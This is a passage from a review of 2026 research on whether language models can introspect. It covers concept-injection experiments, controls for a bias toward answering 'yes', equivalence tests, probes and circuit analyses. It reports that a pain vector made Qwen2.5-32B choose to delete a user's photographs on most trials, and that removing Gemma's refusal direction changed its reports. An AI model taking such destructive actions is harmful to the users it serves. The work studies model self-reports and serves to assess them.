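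Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, got a different result with a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, in which the push toward "yes" accounted for the entire effect. They measured margins, so a low starting point could not hide a push. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the margin rose about as much on the question about an injected thought as on factual questions whose answer is "no" (correlation 0.999, average net signal −0.006 ± 0.033 logits).

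The exact figures are hard to trust because an appendix to the same paper has the same correlation and the same −0.006 ± 0.033 for a different control question (whether 1 + 1 = 3) and a different set of layers and strengths. The appendix's conclusion that the model's "yes" reflects genuine sensitivity to the injection does not follow, because a nearly perfect correlation with the control is what we would expect if the injection made the model more likely to say "yes" to any question. The main text's interpretation is much more plausible, but someone should repeat the measurement.

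### Control questions closer to the real one

A push toward "yes" might not change a model's answer to a question about penguins, but might change its answer when the prompt describes a strange experiment and says that something happens on half the trials. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested this while repeating Lindsey's experiment, using 821 concepts and two of the largest openly available models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B.

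Averaged over injection strengths, Qwen claimed to detect an injection on up to 53.9% of trials, depending on the layer, and Llama on up to 31.7%. Neither made a false alarm, though there were only 30 sham trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. Injection had little effect on answers to most of the plain questions. In one exception, Qwen answered "yes" on 22.7% of injection trials when asked whether it had a special interest in fruits.

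However, Qwen sometimes affirmed false claims on injection trials when the claims used the same format as the injection question. In one version, the prompt said that the researcher could give the model the sensation of having hands and would do so on half the trials. At one layer and strength, Qwen said that it could feel hands on 29% of injection trials. Another prompt asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen always said "no" on sham trials but said "yes" on 16.3% of injection trials at the same layer and strength. When asked whether a researcher had injected a thought into a different model, Qwen said "yes" at many layers as often as it did when asked about itself.

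These answers can't be reports of what the questions ask about, so injection must push Qwen towards "yes" in prompts of this kind. Lederman and Mahowald argue that genuine detection remains at some layers, because there the model affirmed injected thoughts more often than any of the false claims. But we would also expect this if injection pushed Qwen equally on every question and Qwen was already closer to "yes" on the one about injected thoughts. The prompt makes an injected thought sound possible, while the claim about the cow is absurd. We can't tell from a sham rate of 0% on every question how far Qwen was from "yes" on each one before injection.

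They have better evidence against a push toward "yes" that is the same for all questions. They converted the activations at intermediate layers into word probabilities and found that injection made "yes" far more likely relative to "no" in the middle of the network, even on trials where the model went on to deny an injection. On the plain questions, injection mostly had the opposite effect. This shows that the effect depends on the question, although a push toward "yes" that occurs only when the prompt asks about an injection would also explain the results.

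In an earlier version of their paper, they reported that the model answered "yes" more often about itself than about another model, and took this as evidence that it had direct access to its own state. They have since lost confidence in that argument. The question about another model had a longer prompt, and when they asked Qwen about itself in a similarly long prompt, it reported few injections at the same layers. When they shortened the question about another model, Qwen gave many more "yes" answers, though often still fewer than it gave to the original question about itself.

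Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also tried a false description. They told Qwen2.5-Coder that they had retrained its weights to favour a concept, when they had actually injected a vector, and asked whether it detected the retraining. With the document about introspection, its accuracy averaged 84% across injection and sham trials, compared with 70% for the true description. The "yes" depended on the injection in both cases, but did not indicate what kind of change had occurred.

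### What naming the concept adds

A general push towards "yes" would not explain how a model names the injected concept correctly. But adding a vector for bread also makes a model more likely to talk about bread, so a model can name the concept without having detected the injection. Lindsey accepts that naming is unsurprising once the model has said "yes", and considers the "yes" itself the more interesting result. He also checked whether models claimed detection just to have an excuse to mention the word, using a prompt that let a model talk about any concept if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials.

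In the larger replication, the models named the injected concept much less often than they detected an injection. Depending on the layer, Qwen named the right concept on 1.3% to 13.9% of trials and Llama on 0.7% to 12.9%, even though the grading accepted loosely related words. "Apple" made up 74.8% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Qwen answers "apple" 97% of the time when asked to name a word, so the guess may have little to do with the injection. Llama almost never answers that request with "apple", so its guesses need another explanation.

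Lederman and Mahowald found other ways to separate detection from naming:

- They made the model's earlier reply the injected word (for example, "Bread.") instead of "Ok." At one layer, this raised correct naming in Qwen from 6.1% to 23.8%. Detection rose by at most 11.4 points at any layer, and there were still no false alarms.
- They stopped the injection at the end of the prompt. Qwen claimed detection about as often as before, but at later layers it mentioned the injected concept much less.
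- They counted the words before each guess. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, while correct ones came after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer.

They conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is, and that correct names come mostly from the vector's continuing influence. The evidence for separate processes is strong, but it doesn't show that the process behind the "yes" is detection. If injection merely pushed the model into saying "yes", the model would then have to name something, and we would expect the same early, unrelated guesses.

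Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found more information about the injected concept when they asked Qwen2.5-Coder to pick it from a numbered list of nine. The vector was no longer present by then, and they shuffled the list between trials, so a tendency to say the concept's name could not produce the right number. With the most favourable prompt, the choices carried 1.66 bits of information about the concept, out of a possible 3.17. The model identified "programming" on 99.9% of trials and "death" on 89%, but never identified "cats" or "bread".

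This rules out random disturbance as an explanation, but the information was greatest under a prompt where yes/no detection was at chance. The concept evidently still affected the model after the injection ended. Lederman and Mahowald object that such an effect can persist without the model recognising it as an injection, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit on their evidence.

### Tests that a general push cannot pass

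Forced choice avoids the word "yes". Hahami and colleagues showed models several numbered sentences, injected a vector at the words of one sentence, and asked which sentence contained the injected thought. They moved the injection through every position, so a preference for a particular number could not raise the average score. With five sentences, chance is 20%. At the best layer and strength, Llama-3.1-8B chose correctly about 88% of the time, a version with 3 billion parameters did so about 65% of the time, and a version with 1 billion was at or below chance.

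The same 8-billion-parameter model showed no net signal in the yes/no test. The best setting overstates its typical accuracy, which averaged only 16.8% across many layers and strengths in a version with ten sentences, where chance is 10%. Still, information about the injection clearly affected its answers at some settings. The model need not have represented this information as a fact about itself. The vector may have made one sentence stand out, as capital letters would, so that the model was more likely to give that sentence's number.

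Training on examples with known answers raised the smallest Llama's average on this task from 9.6% to 60.6%. Hahami and colleagues also report that the skill carried over to judging which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, where the average rose from 30.2% to 52.2%. Chance on that task is 50%, so the model usually chose the wrong sentence before training and did about as well as guessing afterwards. At the best settings, though, it reached 100%.

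Another of Lindsey's experiments includes a control for a general push. He asked a model which word came to mind when it read a sentence, but wrote the model's reply himself, using an unrelated word such as "bread". When he then asked whether the model had meant to say that, it usually said it was an accident. Opus 4.1 was more likely to say it had meant to if he had injected the vector for "bread" at the earlier sentence.

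Lindsey compared this with trials that had no injection and trials with a vector for an unrelated word, and measured the effect against whichever produced fewer denials. A general push towards accepting the word would have appeared with the unrelated vector too. Injecting "bread" after the reply had no similar effect. These results are good evidence that the answer depended on whether the earlier activations matched the word. The model may only be checking how likely the word was in that context, which he suggests as a possible mechanism.

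### Telling an injection from altered text

Even if the "yes" depends on detecting something, that something might be any oddity, not specifically a change to the activations. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that an experiment with only normal and injection trials can't separate these possibilities, because the model's state is unusual on exactly the trials with an injection. They added trials on which they left the activations unchanged and altered the text instead, telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

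When they could answer only "injection" or "nothing", Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B repeated Lindsey's pattern of few false alarms on normal trials and a fair number of hits on injection trials. They also labelled many altered-text trials as injections. If an observer answers "yes" to altered text as readily as to an altered activation, a d′ calculated from normal and injection trials overstates how well it detects injections in particular.

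The researchers then added a third answer, for altered text. Llama performed near chance and chose "injection" disproportionately often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also largely reproduced Lindsey's result when given two answers but failed when given three. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models' reports are consistent with a general sensitivity to irregularity.

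The two-answer result supports this conclusion better than the three-answer one. A model could have identified the trials with altered text just by reading the prompt. The models' failure to do so suggests that they handled the three-answer question badly, so their answers to it are a poor guide to what they had detected.

Singh and colleagues do not claim to have shown that models can't introspect. They also warn that a model could succeed at their three-way task without monitoring itself. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a number exceeded a threshold would detect many injections. Distinguishing such a mechanism from self-monitoring requires evidence about how the model produces its report, which studies of its internal circuits could provide.

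### Why the results disagree

Hahami and colleagues suggest that the push towards "yes" may be a problem only in small models. The contrast between their 8-billion-parameter Llama and Lindsey's much larger models fits this, but Qwen3-235B affirmed false claims about hands and cows. Size also can't explain different results from the same model. Singh and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues measured an accuracy of only 55% in that model with a bare prompt, but adding any of their documents raised it to between 79% and 94%.

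The wording of the prompt has large effects that no simple account predicts. In Llama-3.3-70B, the document about introspection reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, so injection went from making "yes" more likely to making it less likely. A fixed push towards "yes" can't produce that reversal, but we wouldn't expect it from a model that detects and reports injections either. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues report moderate detection rates and no false alarms across diverse prompts. This is evidence of consistent behaviour, but false alarms are measured on trials without injection, so their absence can't rule out that injection simply pushes the model towards "yes".

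Differences in injection strength are harder to assess because the studies use different units. Hahami and colleagues scaled every vector to a length of 1 before multiplying it by 1 to 5, whereas Lindsey multiplied vectors that kept their original lengths. Hahami and colleagues' yes/no test may have used injections too weak for the model to detect, since their forced-choice test used strengths up to 250. Very strong injections, however, make many replies incoherent. Lederman and Mahowald calculated detection rates from the coherent replies alone, and for Llama they accepted settings where as few as 5% of replies were coherent. Those replies may not be typical of how the model responds to the injection.

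The studies also measured different things. Comparing margins can reveal a push toward "yes" that comparing answers would miss, and the clearest failure comes from the study that compared margins. Researchers could test whether large models really differ by repeating that comparison in them, with control questions that use the same format as the injection question and start equally far from "yes".

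## Controls that separate access to an internal state from imitation

A model can report an internal change without having access to it if something pushes it towards answering "yes". It might also respond to a general disruption, infer the change from its own earlier words, or rely on information about how similar models usually behave. Each of these explanations needs a separate control.

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, combined several of these controls. He took over 78,000 measurements from eight openly available models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. On each trial he gave the model a question from a standard benchmark, altered its activations at one point (for example by setting them to zero), and asked whether its computation had changed and how confident it was. Unlike a vector for "bread", most of these alterations don't represent a concept, so they don't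 make a particular word more likely.

### Giving the same answer every time

Sham trials identify a model that gives the same answer whether or not a change was made. The table shows how often three of the models reported a change, as a share of their usable replies.

| Model | Nothing altered (sham) | Activations altered | Random direction applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 0% | 4.2% |
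| GLM-4-9B | 4.5% | 6.7% | 38.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 89.5% | 94.9% | 100% |

The sham trials show that neither model's answers depended much on the alteration. Judged on the altered trials alone, Mistral would have looked like an excellent detector and Qwen like a very poor one.

The runs with all eight models produced only 508 usable pairs of altered and sham trials, so their results for single models are unreliable. Mistral's d′ was 0.37 over 74 of these pairs, but 0.02 over 3,646 pairs in a larger experiment. Gemma-2-9B had a d′ of 0.53 but an AUROC of only 0.511. Two "yes" answers on 88 altered trials and none on the sham trials would give both figures, after the 1/(2N) correction. Two other models contributed only 10 and 12 pairs because they gave so few usable replies, so the eight-model result comes mostly from the other six.

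The study's best-known figure, a pooled AUROC of 0.5007, comes from the larger experiment, which had 11,216 pairs but only two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. For yes/no answers, the AUROC is ½ + (H − F)/2, so 0.5007 means that "yes" was 0.14 percentage points more common on altered trials than on sham trials.

### Why a null result needs an equivalence test and a positive control

An ordinary significance test checks whether an AUROC differs from 0.5. It can miss a difference when there are too few trials, and a very large experiment can detect one too small to matter. This happened in Ferrara's larger experiment, where the 95% confidence interval for d′ was 0.0017 to 0.0062. The interval excludes zero, but the signal is too weak for anyone to use.

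An equivalence test asks instead whether the effect is small enough to ignore. The researcher chooses a margin, δ, and runs two one-sided tests. One tries to reject the hypothesis that the AUROC is at least 0.5 + δ, and the other that it is at most 0.5 − δ. Rejecting both places the AUROC between the two limits. Ferrara turned the procedure around and calculated the smallest margin that the data would support. For an estimate above 0.5, with SE as its standard error and α as the significance level:

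δ = (AUROC − 0.5) + z(1 − α) × SE

The margin was 0.11 percentage points at the 5% level, and 0.15 points even at the 0.01% level.

This bound is less reliable than it looks because it accounts only for sampling error among pairs in which both replies were usable. Models gave unusable replies more often on altered trials than on sham trials. Ferrara reports that counting these replies as "no" instead of dropping them changed d′ from 0.004 to −0.122, well outside the bound. He takes neither value as evidence of an effect in either direction.

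The bound also depends on the criterion. Suppose a model has a d′ of 1 but answers "yes" on only one sham trial in 10,000. It would answer "yes" on about 33 altered trials in 10,000, and the AUROC calculated from its answers would be only 0.5016. Qwen supplied about two thirds of the pairs and almost always answered "no", so its answers could hardly have produced an AUROC far from 0.5, however much information they were based on.

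Qwen's confidence ratings suggest some sensitivity to the alterations. In the runs with all eight models, its average confidence that nothing had changed was 0.86 on sham trials and 0.62 on altered trials. These ratings separated the two kinds of trial with an AUROC of 0.647 (95% confidence interval 0.572 to 0.723), which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.53. Ferrara interprets this as a signal that affects the model's confidence but not its words. A simpler explanation in signal detection theory is a strict criterion, where the alteration raises the internal response but rarely enough for a "yes", so it appears only as a less confident "no". But Qwen had the highest score of the eight models, and choosing the best of eight makes a chance result more likely. The ratings might also reflect general disruption, since altered trials were compared only with sham trials.

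A broken experiment can also pass an equivalence test. If the program had failed to alter the activations, or had misread every reply as "no", the AUROC would have been almost exactly 0.5 with a very narrow margin. A positive control checks for such failures by testing a case in which the experiment should find an effect. Ferrara trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to report when he had replaced the activations for the first three tokens with a random vector. After training on 400 such vectors, the model answered correctly on all 100 trials with new vectors and all 100 sham trials.

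The resulting d′ of 5.15 is the maximum possible with 100 trials of each kind. The control shows that the procedure can detect a strong signal, but not that it would detect a weak one, so the equivalence test is also needed.

Probes can test whether the alteration left anything to report. Ferrara trained them on two models and tested each on 48 new sets of activations. The probes classified 95.8% correctly in Qwen (46 of 48) and 75.0% in Mistral (36 of 48), and made no errors in deeper layers. But Ferrara averaged the activations over all positions in the prompt, which could include altered positions, so high accuracy doesn't show that the information had reached the end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer.

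### Noticing that something is wrong

A model might detect that its processing has been disrupted without detecting what changed. The usual control for this is to inject a random vector of the same length as the real one. Ferrara argues that this control is too weak, because a random vector mostly misses the directions that the model uses and so disrupts the model less at the same length. He proposes instead adjusting the strength of the random vector until it shifts the model's probabilities for the next word as much as the real vector does.

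Ferrara matched the effect of the random direction to that of the real alteration in only one of the eight models, Qwen2.5-7B, where the shifts were 0.231 and 0.234. In Mistral the random direction had about 40% more effect than the alteration, and for the other six models he used random vectors of a fixed length. He acknowledges these gaps, but they matter more than he suggests because Qwen2.5-7B was also the model that almost always answered "no".

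The results for random directions also complicate the claim that no model could tell when its computation had changed. GLM-4-9B's answers separated random directions from sham trials with a d′ of about 1.4. Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B also reported changes considerably more often with a random direction than with the alteration under test. Ferrara takes this as a sign that the models respond to disturbance in general. That seems right as far as it goes, but it means that some answers did depend on a change inside the model. The null result is about the chosen alterations, not about every change. (The random direction might also have pushed these models towards "yes" without their detecting it, since Ferrara didn't include control questions with false claims.)

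### Reading its own output

If an injection into a model's activations changes what it writes, the model can infer from its own text that something happened. A person reading the text could infer the same, so such a report does not require access to the internal state. To rule out this explanation, researchers can give the same text to a model whose activations they have not altered and check whether it detects the injection equally well.

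The main runs in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* hardly tested this explanation. Ferrara asked his question before the model had written anything, so the observer saw only the original task. He had planned to use the best of three observers (the same model, a stronger model and a trained classifier), but used only the same model for the main results. A stricter control would have made success harder, so it could not have turned a negative result into a positive one.

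The control has a much larger role in a later study, *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026). That study uses a vector that Tagliabue, Dung and Berg found by comparing descriptions of pain with descriptions of fear, sadness and other unpleasant states. Injecting the vector makes some models more willing to take harmful actions, such as deleting a user's photographs. Ferrara wanted to know whether injecting it would also make models report being in pain.

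He injected vectors for pain, sadness and fare while models with 7, 8 or 32 billion parameters answered neutral questions. He also injected random vectors, whose effect on the output matched that of the pain vector to within 3%. In a new turn, he asked the model what had changed and gave it five options: pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push or nothing. He asked this twice about each answer, once with the vector re-applied while the model processed the earlier conversation and once with the same text but no vector. If the model answered correctly only when the vector was re-applied, that would suggest it had information beyond its own words.

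The models very rarely named the right emotion only when the vector was injected. In the models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, Ferrara compared answers with the vector to answers from the text alone in 108 combinations of model, emotion, wording and strength, with 120 trials in each. In 106 of these combinations, there was no trial on which the model named the right emotion with the vector but not from the text alone. In one combination, Llama-3.1-8B named pain on 4 of 120 trials with the vector, but it also did so on 3 of the same trials from the text alone. Qwen2.5-32B never named pain in 2,880 trials with an injected vector.

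The text contained more clues to pain than unaltered models' answers about themselves suggested. Ferrara showed an unaltered model the answers written under the strongest pain injection, presenting them as someone else's writing. It identified pain in 15% to 79% of them, depending on which model had written them. When he showed unaltered models such text and asked about themselves, they named pain on only 5 of 1,800 trials. They probably tended not to attribute pain to themselves, so this text-only control set a low standard. A model that exceeded it would still have had to outperform the outside reader to show that it was using more than the text.

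Ferrara also kept the vector active while the model answered the question about itself. In this setup, strong injection often produced emotional prose instead of a usable answer, and another model had to classify most of the replies. As a control, he asked the same model, with the same vector active, to judge the tone of a neutral passage by someone else. The table shows how often the injected emotion appeared in each kind of answer.

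| Model and injected emotion | Asked about itself | Asked about the neutral passage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, pain | 37.8% | 38.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pain | 1.1% | 5.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fear | 37.2% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, sadness | 43.9% | 28.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, fear | 15.8% | 0% |

Llama found pain in a neutral passage as often as it reported pain in itself (37.8%), so the vector was evidently affecting whatever it wrote. Without the passage as a control, we might have taken the self-reports as evidence that it could report pain. The results for fear and sadness are harder to explain this way. In 6 of 20 comparisons, models named the injected emotion more often about themselves than about the passage, though in two they did the opposite. This may be a weak form of self-report, or an emotional vector may affect sentences beginning with "I" more than judgements of tone.

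The finding that models did not report pain is well supported, because this study has a good positive control and better-placed probes. Probes on the last token before the report separated pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy, compared with 58% to 77% when the model had only the text. Models that Ferrara trained to name the injected state were correct on every new task, although the text was identical in all conditions. The vector also affected behaviour. Given a choice between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, Qwen2.5-32B chose to delete the photographs on about 80% of trials with the pain vector, 29% with the sadness vector and none without an injection. A model's statement that nothing has changed is therefore poor evidence that its internal state is unchanged.

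### Knowing how such models usually behave

A chatbot that predicts it would refuse to help with a burglary is usually right, but it could be relying on general knowledge, since anyone familiar with chatbots could make the same prediction. To test for privileged access, researchers compare a model's predictions about itself with those of an outsider with the same evidence. If a model predicts its own choices correctly 70% of the time and a second model, trained on the same record of those choices, is correct 68% of the time, only the 2-percentage-point difference could come from privileged access.

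*Looking Inward* (Binder et al., 2025) found that models predicted their own behaviour better than an equally trained observer did, according to the summary in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun et al., 2026). This is evidence that the models had information the observer lacked, but not necessarily that they were monitoring themselves. A model asked what it would choose may just go through the same steps as when it chooses, and those steps would be harder for a different model to reproduce.

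Song and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, applied the same standard to a model's reports about its sampling settings. They asked whether a second model could identify those settings as accurately from the same output. Because the second model reads the text generated under those settings, the comparison also tests whether the reporting model could have relied on its own output.

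The observers in studies from 2026 are mostly weaker. Ferrara reports that Singh and colleagues compared models with a classifier that read only the input, and that Lederman and Mahowald asked the same altered model about another model, so their observer was not independent. In Ferrara's own small trial, a model with 7 billion parameters judged one with 0.5 billion, but the observer had no sham trials, so he could not calculate a score. A trained classifier did no better than chance, on only 13 test cases. The outside reader in the pain study comes closer to what is needed, though it judged the emotion in a passage rather than predicting the other model's report.

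Another approach is to give the model a property that nobody could guess. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained models to choose products on behalf of 100 fictional characters. One character might be choosing between washing machines that differ in five features, including noise and price. The researchers set the importance of each feature at random and never stated it in the training data. Later, in a separate conversation, they asked the model to rate the importance of each feature as a number.

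Before this training, all but the smallest models already described their choices better than chance, probably because they used common sense for both the choices and the descriptions. Common sense cannot reveal random weights. After 1,000 steps of training, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters had learned to choose well, and the weights implied by its choices correlated at 0.82 with the true ones. But the weights it reported correlated at only 0.25 with those implied by its choices. After 3,000 steps, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had never trained the model to report the weights. Smaller Qwen3 models trained in the same way learned to choose well but did not learn to report their weights accurately.

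### Accurate reports that bypass the state

A report might not depend on the state it describes, even if it is accurate and no outsider could match it. Suppose a developer writes in the system prompt that the model prefers quiet washing machines. The model then chooses quiet machines and reports that it prefers them. The report is true and hard to guess without seeing the prompt, but the model could have copied it from there. If we removed whatever made the model choose quiet machines, the model might still give the same report.

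Macar and colleagues explain that an intervention can cause an accurate self-report by a path that does not go through the internal state. Morris and Plunkett (2025) call this causal bypassing. They regard detection in concept-injection experiments as the best existing test for ruling it out, because a vector for "bread" has no direct connection with the idea of an injection. But if the injection pushes the model towards answering "yes", that is also a bypass, because it makes the report accurate without the model having registered the injection.

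Behaviour alone gives only indirect evidence about the path. Ferrara proposes reducing the strength of an alteration until it no longer affects the model's output, then checking whether the model still reports it more often than on sham trials. Let m̄ be the average difference in "yes" rates between altered and sham trials, and m₀ the difference that remains as the effect on the output approaches zero. The share of the reports that could come from such direct effects is:

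λ = 1 − m₀/m̄

He could not estimate λ because m̄ was only 0.0014, and dividing by a number so close to zero gives a meaningless result. The formula would be useful only for a model that passed the sham test.

To get direct evidence, researchers must leave the intervention in place, reset the state through which it supposedly affects the report, and check whether the report changes. They can do this in a language model once they have a candidate for that state.

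### Tracing the route to "yes"

Macar and colleagues looked for the route in Gemma 3 27B, using vectors for 500 concepts. They analysed the network with transcoders, which are separately trained approximations that break a layer's processing into simpler units called features. Their account has three steps:

1. The injected vector activates many features in the next few layers, which they call evidence carriers. Each one responds to particular directions, and responds more as the injection gets stronger.
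2. The evidence carriers suppress a smaller set of features in later layers, called gates. The gates are most active when there is no injection, and they make the model more likely to answer "no".
3. With the gates suppressed, "yes" can become the more likely answer.

Resetting the most important gates to their no-injection values, while leaving the injection in place, lowered the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' values from injected runs into runs without an injection made the model report injections up to 25.1% of the time. Most of the effect on the answer therefore passes through the gates, which rules out a direct path from the vector to the word "yes" as the main explanation. Resetting the gates reduced correct naming of the concept only from 57.7% to 46.2%, so naming relies on other routes.

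Macar and colleagues also tested whether detection depends on a single direction that favours "yes". If it did, a vector that raised the margin of "yes" over "no" would lower it when reversed, so a vector and its opposite could not both trigger detection. They took pairs of concepts that the model usually detected, subtracted one vector from the other, and injected the result in both directions. Both versions triggered detection in 23.3% of the pairs. This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the bias explanation, in which injection pushes the model towards "yes" along one direction.

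Many of the gates are active around negative answers to questions in general, so suppressing them might make the model say "yes" to false claims too. Recording the same gates while the model answers well-matched control questions would help settle whether it does.

The training history fits the idea that the model has to learn when to say "no". Before post-training, Gemma reported an injection about as often on sham trials (42.3%) as on injection trials. OLMo 3.1 32B could first tell the two kinds of trial apart after preference training, which teaches a model to favour one of two replies. When the researchers repeated this training themselves, the hit rate was 14.4 percentage points above the false-alarm rate. When they shuffled the preferences, the difference was 0.6 points.

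Macar and colleagues also removed the direction in Gemma's activations responsible for refusing requests. At a lower injection strength, this raised the hit rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and the false-alarm rate from 0.0% to 7.3%. They take the increase as evidence of an ability that the model normally fails to show. The removal may have mostly shifted the criterion, making the model more willing to report an injection but little or no more sensitive to one. Under the equal-variance model, the later rates give a d′ of 1.81. An observer with that d′ and a hit rate of 10.8% would have a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%, close to the 0.0% observed before the removal.

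Zou and colleagues marked ten positions in a prompt, injected a vector at one of them or at none, and asked the model for the position or "none" instead of a yes or no. The text was the same in every case, and they scored only the first token of the answer, so the model could not use its own output as a clue. Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters chose the right position on 44% to 66% of injection trials, against 10% for random guessing. These averages come from concepts selected for high accuracy in earlier tests. Performance depended heavily on the labels. When the positions were labelled with digits in shuffled order, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered "none" on only 13% of the trials without an injection.

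Random vectors of the same length left accuracy below chance, so the size of the change alone did not explain the reports. But Ferrara's objection applies here too, because a random vector of equal length may disrupt the model less.

The researchers studied attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from one position to another. They found a group of 32 "gate heads" that affected whether the model reported a position at all, and one or two "router heads" that affected which position it chose. Resetting the gate heads to the values they have without an injection made the model answer "none" more often, even when the router heads still carried information about the location. When the gate heads received values from an injection at one position and the router heads received values from an injection at another, the model usually chose the second position. Making the router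 heads attend to a different position tended to change the answer to that position.

The researchers selected the gate heads for their effect on the answer, so an effect was unsurprising. But it persisted with new concepts and new text, and random groups of heads had less effect. This is good evidence that the answer depends on information read from the altered position. However, that position may simply have stood out, as in the earlier forced-choice test with numbered sentences.

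Macar and colleagues, by contrast, found that no single attention head or attention layer was critical for detection, perhaps because the tasks differ. A model can't name the affected position unless information about it reaches the end of the prompt, and only attention heads can carry it there. In the standard form of concept injection, however, the researcher alters the end of the prompt directly.

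### Do decisions and reports share a cause?

Atkinson and colleagues tested whether the same parts of a model's network contribute to its choices and to its reports about its preferences, as they should if the reports depend on the preferences themselves. They estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to each task, then compared the two sets of contributions using a measure that is 1 when the sets are in the same proportions and 0 when they are unrelated.

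They compared 32 models that reported their weights accurately with 32 that did not, though all 64 made good choices. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others, a difference of 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.36). Contributions to reports peaked at layer 38 in both groups. Contributions to choices also peaked at layer 38 in the accurate reporters, but at layer 49 in the others. The inaccurate reporters seem to have stored the preferences too late in the network for the parts that produce reports to use them.

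In this comparison, all the accurate models started from the version with 3,000 steps of training and all the inaccurate ones from the version with 1,000 steps. The longer training could have increased the similarity for reasons unrelated to accuracy. A better test would compare accurate and inaccurate models that started from the same version.

Another experiment supports the explanation based on layers. A Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters did not learn to report accurately when the researchers trained all 40 of its layers. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20, which forced it to store the preferences in those layers, its reports were much more accurate.

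### Has a trained model gained access or a new detector?

Training a model to report injections can produce perfect scores, but it may do so by building a new detector. Given correct labels, the model could learn to read its activations as a linear probe does and report the result. Its success would then tell us little about what the original model had access to. Ferrara acknowledges that his training may create an ability to report injections instead of revealing an existing one.

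One control is to test a trained model on states it was not trained on. Ferrara trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to name six injected vectors, including pain, fear and joy, then injected five others. Both models named the trained states on every new task. With the question format from training, Qwen named the new states correctly on 0% to 6% of trials and Llama on none. Many of the errors followed the geometry of the vectors. For example, Qwen always called sadness "pain", which was the closest trained vector.

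These results suggest that the models had learned to recognise particular vectors. But training had never rewarded the answers "sadness" or "anger", so the models may also have learned to avoid them. With a differently worded question, Qwen named anger correctly on 51% of trials, which a simple lookup of six vectors would not explain.

The model in Ferrara's earlier positive control generalised to new random vectors, but it only had to say whether an alteration had occurred, so one rule covering the whole class could have been enough. Fonseca Rivera and Africa report better results for naming in *Steering Awareness*. According to Macar and colleagues, the paper's best results on concepts not in the training data were 95.5% for detection and 71.2% for identification. Ferrara notes that this skill transferred only to concepts whose vectors were close to those used in training.

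Macar and colleagues used a form of training that is less likely to create a new detector. They trained a single vector and added it to Gemma's activations on every trial, whether or not there was an injection. For concepts not used in training, detection rose by about 75 percentage points, with no false alarms. A constant vector can't by itself distinguish injections from sham trials, so the rest of the network must have been able to do so. But the vector may have changed which parts of the network the answer depended on, since the main gate mattered less with the vector in place and features in later layers mattered more.

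The washing-machine experiment by Atkinson and colleagues gives the best evidence that a model can gain access to an internal state without being trained to detect it. No training example rewarded a correct report, so the model must have used an existing ability to describe what it had learned. However, it described a lasting preference attributed to a fictional character, and a model that can do this may still be unable to report a temporary change in its activations.
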